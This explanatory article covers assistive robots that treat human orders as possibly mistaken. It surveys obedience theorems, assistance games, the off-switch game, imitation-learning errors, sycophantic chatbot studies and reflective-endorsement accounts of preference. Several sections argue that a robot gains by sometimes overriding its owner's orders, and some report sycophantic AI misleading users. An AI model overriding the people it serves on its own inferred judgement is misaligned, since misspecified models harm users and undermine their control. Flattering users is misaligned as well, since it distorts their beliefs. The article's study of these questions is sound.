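# Assistive robots that treat human decisions as possibly mistaken

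## Three ways a robot can use a human decision

An assistive robot is a machine that acts on a person's behalf, such as an arm that feeds someone who cannot lift a spoon or a car that drives its owner home. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses "robot" for any autonomous system, so a program that books hotel rooms counts too. All of these machines rely on human decisions: the orders a person gives, the corrections she makes, and the choices a robot sees her make. Some of those decisions are mistakes, meaning that she would reject them by her own standards if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them over. A mistaken order can look exactly like a sound one to an observer.

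Milli and colleagues describe two cases. In one, a self-driving car is going too fast in the snow, and its owner tries to take over. In the other, a child in the car accidentally turns on the manual driving mode. The car receives the same instruction both times, to let a human drive, but it should hand over control only to the owner. No rule based only on the instruction can get both cases right, so the car has to consider who gave the instruction and why it was probably given.

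### Obeying, imitating and inferring

In decision theory, a *reward function* gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is for the person. In the simplest version, which Milli and colleagues use, the number is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's safety, speed and comfort, with weights specific to that person. A *policy* is a rule for which action an agent takes in each situation, or for how likely it is to take each action.

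An obedient robot always follows the latest order. When the child hits the switch, the car goes into manual mode, regardless of what it has learned about the road or the family. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot provides less value than it could whenever the person is not perfectly rational.

An imitating robot learns from records of what people did and reproduces it. If the records include rides on which a child accidentally hit the switch to manual, a robot that copies them accurately will switch itself to manual on similar rides about as often as the children did, because nothing in the training marks those switches as accidents.

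An inferring robot uses the decision as evidence to update its estimate of what the person wants. It then takes the action that scores best on the updated estimate. The child's press is very weak evidence about whether manual driving would be good for anyone on board, so the car keeps driving.

Copying a decision and inferring the rule behind it can look the same until circumstances change. Quanta Magazine describes a two-armed robot in Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin that watched a person set a table and put a fork to the left of a plate. At first the robot could not tell whether forks go to the left of plates or on that spot on the table. If someone moves the plate, a robot that copies the placement still puts the fork on the original spot, while a robot that has inferred the rule puts it to the left of the plate. Niekum's group also gave robots demonstrations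 ranked from worse to better. A robot can look for what becomes more common as the demonstrations improve, and so learn to do a task far better than the people who demonstrated it, which it could not do by copying them.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and the assistance game

The standard technique for the inferring robot is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which uses a person's behaviour to infer the reward function they were pursuing. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a reward function and produces behaviour.

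In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out two flaws in having a robot pursue whatever objective this technique produces. One is that the robot would adopt the person's desires as its own, so a robot that learned from someone's morning behaviour that she wants coffee would want coffee itself. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell imagines a robot that studies someone's morning routine and ends up washing its own face. A useful robot would have the coffee ready while she washes hers. The solution is to give the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward, and to let it learn what that reward is.

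The other, more fundamental flaw is that the technique assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching and does the task as efficiently as she can. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from her will slow down, explain, and show it where the spare coffee is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recast the problem as a two-player game, the simplest member of a family now known as *assistance games*. The game starts with a random state of the world and random reward parameters, θ, which determine what the person wants. The person sees θ, but the robot knows only how probable each θ was beforehand. In every round, both players observe the state, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, determined by θ, and the world moves to its next state. The robot can do just as well without remembering the history of the game, provided it keeps track of the current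 state and its own probabilities for θ.

Because the person and the robot share a score, the person has a reason to act in ways that show the robot what she values, as *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) also stresses. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person needs office supplies. She first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1.

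Suppose θ is 0.51, so she likes paperclips slightly more. If she acts as if she were alone, she makes two paperclips and scores 1.02. A robot that began with every θ equally likely, and that assumes she chooses perfectly, can conclude only that θ is above one half. The average over that range is 0.75, so the robot makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she scores 0.02 less on her own turn, but a robot that reads this choice as near-indifference will make 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. Making one of each is therefore her best choice, although anyone who scored her turn in isolation would call it a tiny mistake.

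The basic game assumes that the person knows θ, and its optimal solutions assume that she plays well. Later versions relax these assumptions. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, study a robot that does not know the reward and whose partner may play suboptimally and responds to whatever policy the robot adopts. They show that the robot can learn the reward efficiently when its policies have a large effect on how the world changes, presumably because it can then put the partner in many different situations and see what she does in each.

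### Noisy rationality

Strict inverse reinforcement learning assumes that every choice is the best one by the person's own reward function, so no choice can count as a mistake. If a choice looks bad, the observer must have had the wrong reward function. The observer would have to conclude that the child wanted manual mode.

The usual repair is to model the person as *noisily rational*. She chooses better options more often than worse ones, with probabilities that follow

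P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of the option).

The *rationality parameter* β sets how closely her choices follow value. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit she always picks the best option. Milli and colleagues instead divide by β, so a large β in their formulas means an erratic person. From here on, a larger β always means a more rational person, so the β = 2 in their simulations becomes 0.5.

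With only two options, the chance that she picks the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)), where d is the difference in value between them. Suppose that one of the car's two driving modes is better than the other by d = 2, and that the car calculates from its sensor data odds of 20 to 1 that automatic is better.

- The owner has β = 2. She picks the better mode with probability 0.98, so her grab for the wheel is about 55 times as likely if manual is better as it is if manual is worse. That outweighs the 20 to 1. The odds now favour manual by nearly 3 to 1, and the car hands over.
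- The child has β = 0.1 and picks the better mode with probability 0.55. The press is only 1.2 times as likely if manual is better. The odds for automatic barely move, from 20 to 1 down to about 16 to 1, and the car keeps driving.

The order and the starting belief were the same in both cases, and β made all the difference. (A real car would also start from different beliefs, since a child at the wheel is a much worse prospect than an adult.)

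The formula assumes that people are more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. If the owner's β stays at 2 but the difference between the modes shrinks to 0.1, her chance of choosing correctly falls from 0.98 to 0.55. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use the same model in *The Off-Switch Game*, a study of when a robot should let a person switch it off, and acknowledge that it covers only a very simple kind of suboptimality. A person can also make a large mistake every time, with complete confidence, and random noise describes that poorly.

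### Where mistakes come from

So it matters why a decision went wrong, because different causes leave different traces of what the person wanted.

*Slips of execution*, in which a person intends the right action but her hand does something else, are the easiest case. Milli and colleagues mention a pointer that jitters across a shared screen because of network lag, for which Gutwin and co-workers displayed a prediction of the path the user meant to take. In assistive teleoperation, where a person steers a robot through input that may be noisy, the robot likewise acts on its estimate of her intent instead of the raw signal. A slip is not evidence of poor judgement, and this matters for assistive robots. A tremor is a reason to doubt which button a person meant to press, but not to doubt her choice. *The Off-Switch Game* suggests that a responsible driverless car taking a toddler to preschool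 would not give the toddler any way to switch it off. The paper adds that this argument rests on the toddler's limited capacity to reason and clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

*False beliefs* cause mistakes earlier in the decision process. Suppose a woman wants sugar for her coffee and asks her kitchen robot for the jar on the left because she thinks it holds sugar, but it holds salt. She asks for the jar she meant to ask for, but it doesn't contain what she wants. A robot that ignores her belief will infer that she takes salt in her coffee, and it will become more confident of this each time she repeats the request.

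People also make mistakes through *short-sighted or inconsistent planning*. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, holds that nobody can compute which action now leads to the best outcome far in the future. In Quanta Magazine's account of his view, people instead have vague long-term goals and more definite medium-term ones, and give most of their attention to their immediate circumstances. They also contradict themselves over time. For example, a man might tell his robot at night to wake him at six, then tell it at six to go away. Unless he learned something overnight, at least one of those orders was a mistake by his own standards, though we can't tell which from the orders alone. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built models of people who have false beliefs and are inconsistent over time.

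A person may also *not yet know her own tastes*. Dorsa Sadigh, a human–robot interaction researcher at Stanford, told Quanta that anyone asked what they want from an autonomous car will answer "collision avoidance". But cars that put safety above everything go slowly and brake so often that their passengers feel sick. Someone who orders the most cautious setting on her first ride hasn't found out how much she minds the braking. She has made no slip, and she need not believe anything false about how the car drives. This breaks the assumption that the person sees θ, since she doesn't yet have a settled preference for the robot to recover. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, lists people who don't know their own preferences among the extensions of the basic assistance game, and credits the work to Chan and colleagues (2019).

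Finally, some decisions *only look mistaken*, because the observer lacks a fact. The owner who grabs the wheel in the snow is making things worse by the car's calculations, but she may have seen ice that its sensors missed. *The Off-Switch Game* notes in a footnote that even a robot that knew a person's utility function exactly could choose an action she knows would be disastrous, if she has key information that it lacks. The person who made one paperclip and one staple is another example, since her choice looks wrong only to someone who doesn't realize she was teaching. An inferring robot that ignores this possibility will treat a person's decision as irrational when the robot is the one missing information.

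### Early history

The idea that a machine should serve the intent behind an instruction is much older than this mathematics. In the 1960s, Warren Teitelman wrote a Lisp package called "Do What I Mean", which corrected trivial errors automatically or with a little help from the user. *Toward a Programming Laboratory* (Teitelman, 1969) describes his PILOT system as an interface between users and their programs. PILOT checked for errors and acted to correct them based on the user's earlier instructions. Critics complained that "Do What I Mean" was tuned to the typing mistakes Teitelman tended to make, and renamed it "Do What Teitelman Means". Any program that corrects people relies on assumptions about how they make mistakes, and those assumptions may fit its author better than anyone else.

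In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) argued that an agent should not "slavishly obey". They imagined a software robot that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. Their remedy was a set of standing constraints that take priority over direct orders. A robot under such a constraint has to archive the files first, find another way, or refuse. Someone has to write down in advance what counts as harm, so the robot doesn't infer what the user wants. Weld and Etzioni also considered a "vigilant" agent, which prevents a person from harming herself, and saw a primitive form of it in the prompt to confirm that you *really* want to delete all your files. They guessed that users would find vigilance extremely annoying, and worried that an agent with no representation of other people's goals would tidy up after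 someone who was still working.

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) makes inference central. It proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that the machine should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Human error is therefore a problem for the whole programme, because people often choose badly. Russell told Quanta that human behaviour is so far from rational that it could be very hard to reconstruct people's true preferences from it, and that the preferences themselves change, sometimes with a passing mood. According to a reviewer who writes as TurnTrout, the book's answer is to use scientific knowledge of human irrationality to account for it. The robot would then need to model how people err as well as what they want.

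## What a robot loses by always obeying

An obedient robot does exactly as well as its orders. If the person chooses well four times in five, so does the robot. Milli and colleagues used a model based on this observation to show how much value a robot loses by obeying and when it loses none.

### Obedience and autonomy advantage

In each round of the model, the person looks at the situation and orders an action. The robot then takes that action or a different one. As in the assistance game, they share a reward and only the person knows θ. Here the reward depends on what the robot does, and the robot can learn about θ only from her orders, some of which may be wrong.

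Milli and colleagues then measure two quantities. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot carries out the latest order. *Autonomy advantage* is the extra reward that the robot can expect compared with carrying out that order:

advantage = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action].

A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0 in every round, because the action it takes is the one its owner ordered. So a robot with a positive advantage must disobey sometimes. Disobedience doesn't guarantee a positive advantage, though, since a robot can disobey constantly and make its owner worse off.

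### Three theorems

By Theorem 1, the best possible robot is an inferring robot, and its advantage is never negative. This robot averages θ over all the values that are still possible, weighting each by its probability given the orders so far, and takes the action that scores highest on that average. The average is enough because the reward is a weighted sum of features. The robot's advantage is never negative because obeying is always one of its options, so it departs from the order only when another action has a higher expected reward. The guarantee covers only expected reward, so any single act of disobedience can still turn out badly.

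Theorem 2 describes the long-run behavior of any inferring robot whose estimate of θ converges on the truth. Once such a robot knows θ, it takes the best action whatever the order was. Its advantage over an obedient robot therefore approaches the average gap between the best action and the ordered one, which is the most any robot could gain. Its obedience falls to the probability that an order is optimal, because it carries out only the orders that match what it would have done anyway. The worse a person's orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by not relying on them.

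Theorem 3 states that the best possible robot always obeys if, and only if, the person is perfectly rational. If she never makes a mistake, each order rules out every θ under which some other action would have been better. Her order is then the best action under every remaining θ, so it is also the best on average across them. Conversely, if the best possible robot always obeys, its advantage is zero in every round. By Theorem 2 its advantage approaches the maximum, so the maximum must also be zero, which means that her orders are always optimal. The converse requires that the robot's starting beliefs don't exclude the true θ, and that the person's way of choosing stays the same over time.

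So if a person makes mistakes, however rarely, the robot can gain by not always obeying her. The theorems don't establish how quickly this gain appears, which Milli and colleagues studied in simulations. In each round, the simulated person chose from ten actions, each with ten features. The program drew the features and her weights from a normal distribution, and her β was 0.5. The robot used the θ that made her past orders most probable, which takes less computation than the full average. Over 100 rounds, its advantage rose towards the maximum, while its obedience fell towards the share of orders that were optimal.

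Milli and colleagues also varied β from 1 down to 0.1 and followed the robot for up to 500 rounds. When the person was less rational, the maximum advantage was higher, but the robot approached it more slowly because erratic orders provide less information about θ. A robot may therefore gain less at first from serving an erratic person than a careful one, although it can eventually gain more.

### Tea or coffee

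For example, say a person has a fixed preference for either tea or coffee, and her robot starts with no information about which. Each morning she orders one of the two, and 80% of the time she orders the one she prefers. A tea order is four times as likely from someone who prefers tea as from someone who prefers coffee, so each tea order multiplies the odds that she prefers tea by 4, and each coffee order divides them by 4.

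Suppose she has ordered tea four times and then orders coffee. The odds for tea are 4⁴ / 4 = 4³, or 64 to 1, so the inferring robot brings tea, while the obedient robot brings coffee.

The inferring robot is simply going with the majority of her orders, so its performance is easy to calculate.

| Orders heard, including today's | Robot brings the drink she prefers | Robot carries out today's order |
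|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |
| 5 | 94% | 81% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 80% |

On the first morning the robot has only the order to go on, so it obeys and gains nothing. By the fifth morning it brings the right drink 94% of the time, 14 percentage points more often than if it always obeyed. The last row illustrates Theorem 2, because the robot's obedience rate has dropped to 80%, the rate at which her orders are correct.

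If a person orders correctly only 60% of the time, her robot could eventually gain 40 points over obeying instead of 20. But each of her orders shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so after five orders the robot is right 68% of the time, a gain of 8 points. It needs 17 orders for its gain to exceed that of the robot with the more careful owner.

### What the theorems assume

All of this depends on the robot having the right model of the person. Suppose she likes tea when she has slept well and coffee when she hasn't, and she ordered coffee after a bad night. The robot can't tell how she slept, so it treats the order as one of her occasional mistakes and brings tea. The odds of 64 to 1 would be correct if she always preferred the same drink, but her preference depends on how she slept.

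A person who wants coffee after a bad night's sleep and tea otherwise, and who sleeps badly one night in five, will order tea four times as often as coffee if she always orders what she wants. So will a person who always wants tea but orders coffee by mistake 20% of the time. A robot that learns from a long record of orders will bring both of them tea every morning. Compared with obeying, this raises the share of mornings when the tea drinker gets what she wants from 80% to 100%, but lowers it for the bad sleeper from 100% to 80%. More orders don't help the bad sleeper, because they only make the robot more certain that she wants tea.

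One can describe the failure either as her reward changing from day to day while the model assumes it is fixed, or as the model leaving out a feature, sleep. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that a robot whose model is missing features can do worse than an obedient one, and they warn that the "autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret."

The theorems also assume that rounds are independent, so nothing the robot does now affects the situations it will face later. That is roughly true of hot drinks but not of a car, where one bad order can end the journey. Under this assumption, the robot also never has to try something just to learn from it.

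The person in the model doesn't react to the robot either. Her orders depend only on the situation and on θ, so she doesn't get annoyed, start choosing more carefully or repeat herself after the robot overrules her. A real person who asks for coffee and gets tea will probably ask again. If the robot treats each request as independent, three more requests bring the odds from 64 to 1 down to even, and only a fourth guarantees her coffee. A sensible robot would learn much more from the first repetition, since she is unlikely to repeat a slip after seeing the result.

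### Inherited errors and amplified errors

The theorems show that an obedient robot repeats a person's errors, but not that it adds to them. If 20% of her orders are wrong, an obedient robot gets 20% of the drinks wrong, and so does a robot that imitates her choices in the same proportions. A robot amplifies mistakes only if the bad outcomes are more numerous or more serious than the bad decisions behind them.

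The simplest way a robot can make a human mistake worse is by repeating it. A carer who holds the spoon too high feeds one person badly. If a manufacturer trains a feeding arm on her movements and sells ten thousand copies, ten thousand people get the spoon too high. The share of bad meals is no larger than hers was, but far more people eat them. Because every arm has the same fault, people can't notice it by comparing arms, as they could with ten thousand human carers whose faults differed. This is mainly a problem for robots that copy people, since an order someone gives her own robot usually affects only her household.

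Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can also compound within a single task when a robot learns by copying a demonstrator. The robot has examples only from situations the demonstrator faced. One wrong move can put it in a situation the demonstrator never faced, where it has nothing to copy and is likely to go wrong again.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a robot that copies a demonstrator picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator visits, and the loss on each step is at most 1. Over a task of T steps, the robot's total loss can exceed the demonstrator's by up to T²ε, and some tasks do show this quadratic growth.

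*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first error. If it has probability ε of making an error at each step, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and ruins the remaining T − t + 1 steps of a T-step task. If ε is one in a thousand, a 100-step task loses 4.9 steps on average, and a 200-step task loses 18.8, almost four times as many. If each error ruined only its own step, the losses would be about 0.1 and 0.2.

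Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The robot attempts the task, the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the robot trains again on all the examples collected so far. The gap between the robot's performance and the expert's then grows in proportion to the length of the task, T, instead of T², provided the expert could recover from any of the robot's errors within a few steps. If she couldn't, the guarantee may be no better than for plain copying. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster, Block and Misra, later re-examined how the difficulty of plain copying depends on the length of the task.

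These results are about the robot's errors in copying. The bound compares the robot with the demonstrator, who may be flawless. If she does make mistakes, a perfect copy repeats them at the same rate, and DAgger doesn't correct them because it treats her answers as the truth. Compounding error is a good reason to worry about imitating robots, but it doesn't show that human mistakes grow when a robot copies them.

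### Feedback between people and systems

A system can amplify people's own errors when it learns a bias from them and passes it back. Glickman and Sharot demonstrated this in experiments with 1,401 participants (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024).

In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second at a time, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but the participants answered "more sad" for 53% of all the arrays, a small but statistically significant bias. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements. The network classified 65% of 300 new arrays as more sad.

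When the researchers trained the network on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and showed almost no bias. They suspected that it exaggerated the bias in the human answers because those answers were so noisy, and tested this with artificial labels. With accurate labels, 3% of which they had switched towards "sad", the network's bias was also 3%. With random labels that had the same 3% tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. Always giving the more common answer is a classifier's best strategy when the picture contains no information about the label.

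New participants then worked with the biased network, judging each array, seeing the network's answer, and choosing whether to change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the network's judgement also shifted towards "sad". At baseline, they had a slight initial bias towards "sad" that wore off with practice, and they averaged 49.9% "sad" answers. While working with the network they averaged 56.3%, reaching 61.4% in the last block.

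Another group of participants went through the same procedure with people in place of the network. The people who studied the first group's answers did not exaggerate the bias significantly. Participants who then saw those people's answers while doing the task did not become more biased, and they switched their own answers in only 11% of disagreements. To separate the content of the answers from their source, Glickman and Sharot told some participants that the network's answers came from a person, and others that a person's answers came from an AI. The bias grew in both groups, to about 55% in the last block, but it grew less than when participants knew they were seeing an AI's answers. So people picked up the bias partly because the network's answers were more biased and partly because they thought an AI had produced them.

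The experiment covered only one cycle of the loop. The people who became more biased had not supplied the training data, and nobody retrained the network on their new answers. Bias could plausibly keep growing with each cycle, but the experiment did not test this.

Algorithms can also make people's own judgements better or worse. In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving from left to right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and working with one that always overestimated shifted their own estimates upwards. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large.

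The random-label result is also a warning about robots that infer what people want. Much like the network, the tea robot turns a tendency in someone's orders into a rule. This removes the tea drinker's mistakes because her tendency is right and her errors are scattered, but with the faces, the tendency was itself the error. A robot that treats every mistake as random noise can correct scattered errors and still exaggerate consistent ones.

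### Assistants that agree too much

*Sycophantic* chatbots, which agree with their users too readily, are the closest thing to an obedient robot that researchers have tested on large numbers of people, although agreeing with someone differs from carrying out their orders.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that a sycophantic assistant can mislead even a perfectly logical user. Suppose the assistant gives her examples that fit her hypothesis instead of a fair sample from the world. If she mistakes them for a fair sample, each one makes her more confident. But the assistant chose them to fit her hypothesis, so they contain no new information about whether it is true. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, belief in each hypothesis does not change, even though each user grows more confident in her own.

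They tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and their confidence in it. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule.

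With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. With random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points. When researchers told the chatbot to praise participants' thinking but didn't tell it which sequences to show, 11.8% found the rule, slightly more than with the default. This suggests that the selection of examples did more harm than the flattery did. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the puzzle was abstract and the stakes were low.

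In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves as more in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as higher in quality and trusted it more. The study compared two chatbots, so we can't tell from it whether people would have been better off with no chatbot.

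*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included that comparison, and its results make the answer less simple. About 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decision problems, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

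The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no chat did, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on problems with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to drive choices further apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect but did not reverse it. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, so people seem to like agreement only up to a point.

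These findings are compatible. Sycophancy reinforces what people already think, but an assistant that also tells them things they hadn't considered can outweigh this effect. In the number puzzle, the default chatbot mostly showed people what they expected, and they learned little. A robot that silently carries out every order is worse than either chatbot in this respect, because it offers no information that could change the person's mind. It could avoid this harm and still carry out the order by mentioning the problem.

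### From software to robots

None of these experiments on feedback and sycophancy involved a physical robot. But the network's exaggeration of the bias in its training data should carry over to robots, since it depended on noisy human labels and not on the system's purpose. A lifting robot that learns from nurses' quick judgements about whether a patient is in pain could turn a slight tendency to answer "no" into a strong one.

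The effect on people is harder to apply to robots. Participants in the face experiment judged pictures they had seen for half a second, and a wrong answer had no consequences they could notice. A person who gets the wrong drink finds out at the first sip, which should make it harder for a robot to teach her a false belief about what she likes. But other physical consequences appear slowly. If someone asks her robot to do all the lifting and it always obeys, she may not notice for months that her arms are getting weaker. The experiments also don't show whether people defer more or less to a machine that moves around their home than to text on a screen.

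Compounding error is probably worse for robots than for language models, because a robot arm chooses positions and forces on a continuous scale, while a language model chooses from a fixed list of words or word fragments. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that copying errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous, even in systems that look harmless, but at most polynomially when actions are discrete. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out exponential growth. Plain copying avoids the problem when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. A feeding arm may therefore learn better from a carer whose hand sometimes wanders and recovers than from one who never misses.

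## What a person would endorse on reflection

To call a decision a mistake, a robot needs some standard other than the decision itself. Consider a woman who smokes every day, wishes she could quit, and regrets each cigarette. If she asks her household robot to fetch her cigarettes, whether that request is a mistake depends on the standard the robot uses. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use a similar smoker to make the point that a model can predict someone's behaviour well and still miss what they value.

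### Four candidate standards

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a very powerful AI should aim for, starts with an easier case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing over box A wouldn't help. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond, and he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. These reasons all favour box B, but they rely on different standards, which can lead to different conclusions about the smoker.

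If the standard is her *present choice*, the robot should fetch the cigarettes. Only slips count as mistakes under this standard. It also doesn't determine which order the robot should follow when the man orders a six o'clock alarm and then sends the robot away, since each order was his choice when he gave it.

If the standard is her *stated goal*, which is to quit, the order is a mistake. But people can state goals for bad reasons, and she may have stated this one only because her doctor was in the room. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, add that a goal may be too trivial to matter. In a formal model by Newman and colleagues (2022), the person sets a goal and the robot helps her reach it. London and Heidari object that the robot would count as helping even if the goal had little to do with her well-being. They would judge assistance by whether it advances her life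 plan, meaning the projects that matter to her. A life plan is a better guide than a passing goal, although a person can build one on a false belief too.

The order is also a mistake by the standard of *later satisfaction*, because she regrets each cigarette. But satisfaction depends partly on luck. A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely may be content with his decision. Satisfaction also depends on what the robot does in the meantime. A robot could make the order count as a success by persuading her over the next few months that smoking suits her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only test, we can't tell a system that respects people from one that changes what they want.

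*Endorsement on reflection* is the approval a person would give after learning the relevant facts and reasoning carefully. The smoker probably wouldn't approve of the robot fetching her cigarettes, given how she feels about her habit. This doesn't follow from the health risks alone, and she might well approve if she had a month to live. By this standard, the drunk driver made a mistake even though he got home. If the robot persuades the smoker to enjoy her habit, her new approval counts only if she would still be persuaded once she was well informed.

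### Better-informed versions of oneself

Philosophers have worked out this standard by imagining an improved version of a person advising the actual one. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full knowledge of his own body, mind and circumstances and no failures of reasoning or imagination. Lonnie-Plus knows that clear fluids would help. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to seek if Lonnie-Plus were in Lonnie's position.

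It matters that the adviser wants things for the actual person. Michael Smith, who defends a related account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994), has illustrated this with an example from Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost badly and feels like hitting his opponent with the racket. A fully rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, he might lose his temper and hit the man. His rational self would therefore advise him to leave the court, even though the rational self would stay to shake hands.

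An idealised version of a smoker, one without cravings, could keep a packet of cigarettes in the kitchen for guests, but she would not want the actual smoker to keep one there. A robot that copied the idealised version's behaviour would leave the cigarettes on the counter.

Railton and Smith disagree about how much to idealise a person. Railton adds information and corrects reasoning, which may still leave two people wanting quite different things. Smith also requires a person's desires to form a coherent whole, and expects all fully rational people to agree about what to do in given circumstances. A household robot only has to estimate what its owner would want, so it doesn't need that agreement.

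Yudkowsky's version is the one AI researchers know best. He describes our "volition" as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The last condition allows for changes in character as well as knowledge. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If he became that person, he would be horrified by his decision, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

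Yudkowsky also names three ways such an estimate can be weak. *Spread* is how unpredictable the person's wishes would be. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone told him where the diamond was, so the distance is short. If the distance is long, the person as she is now would not understand the result.

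The "coherent" part of the proposal combines the volitions of all humanity, which raises difficulties that a robot serving one person can avoid. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal, that human values may never converge and that it would be difficult to build. The article adds that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

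Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and like to interfere. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the helper should accept that. He exempts his imagined superintelligence from this rule, but a household robot that uses its owner's orders and habits to guess what she wants is much more like the human helper.

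### What a designer has to decide

"Informed" and "rational" are too imprecise to specify what a robot should do. Two designers could both build a robot that respects what people would endorse on reflection, and the robots could still act differently in the cigarette example.

The designer has to choose which facts to add. Lonnie-Plus knows everything about Lonnie, but a robot can add only what its model of the world contains. If a car's sensors have missed ice on the road, the adviser it constructs for its owner won't know about the ice either. The designer also has to choose how to present the facts. A smoker could learn much the same fact from a table of death rates or from sitting with a man who is dying of emphysema, and she might choose differently depending on which it was. A designer who makes the harms vivid should presumably make the pleasures vivid too, because a one-sided presentation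 would fix the result in advance.

The designer also has to choose which faults to remove. Bad arithmetic is an easy case. Cravings are harder, because a robot that discounts all of them will conclude that nobody really wants ice cream. Yudkowsky's answer is to count only the desires the person would want counted. The robot then discounts the smoker's craving for cigarettes, because she wishes she didn't have it, but counts a craving for ice cream if the person enjoys having it. But the robot needs a method for working out which desires she would disown, and that method is itself a kind of idealisation. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different starting definitions might lead to different stable end points.

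What a person would endorse also depends on how long they reflect. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and would find a much simpler way if he thought for another week. Nobody would object to that extra week. But a hunter-gatherer who needed years of education to answer a question would be a different man by the end, and Yudkowsky asks whether the man at the start would recognise him. A designer could stop the reflection when further thought no longer changes the answer, although the answer might never settle. For a household robot, it seems safer to stop at whatever the person would accept after a short explanation.

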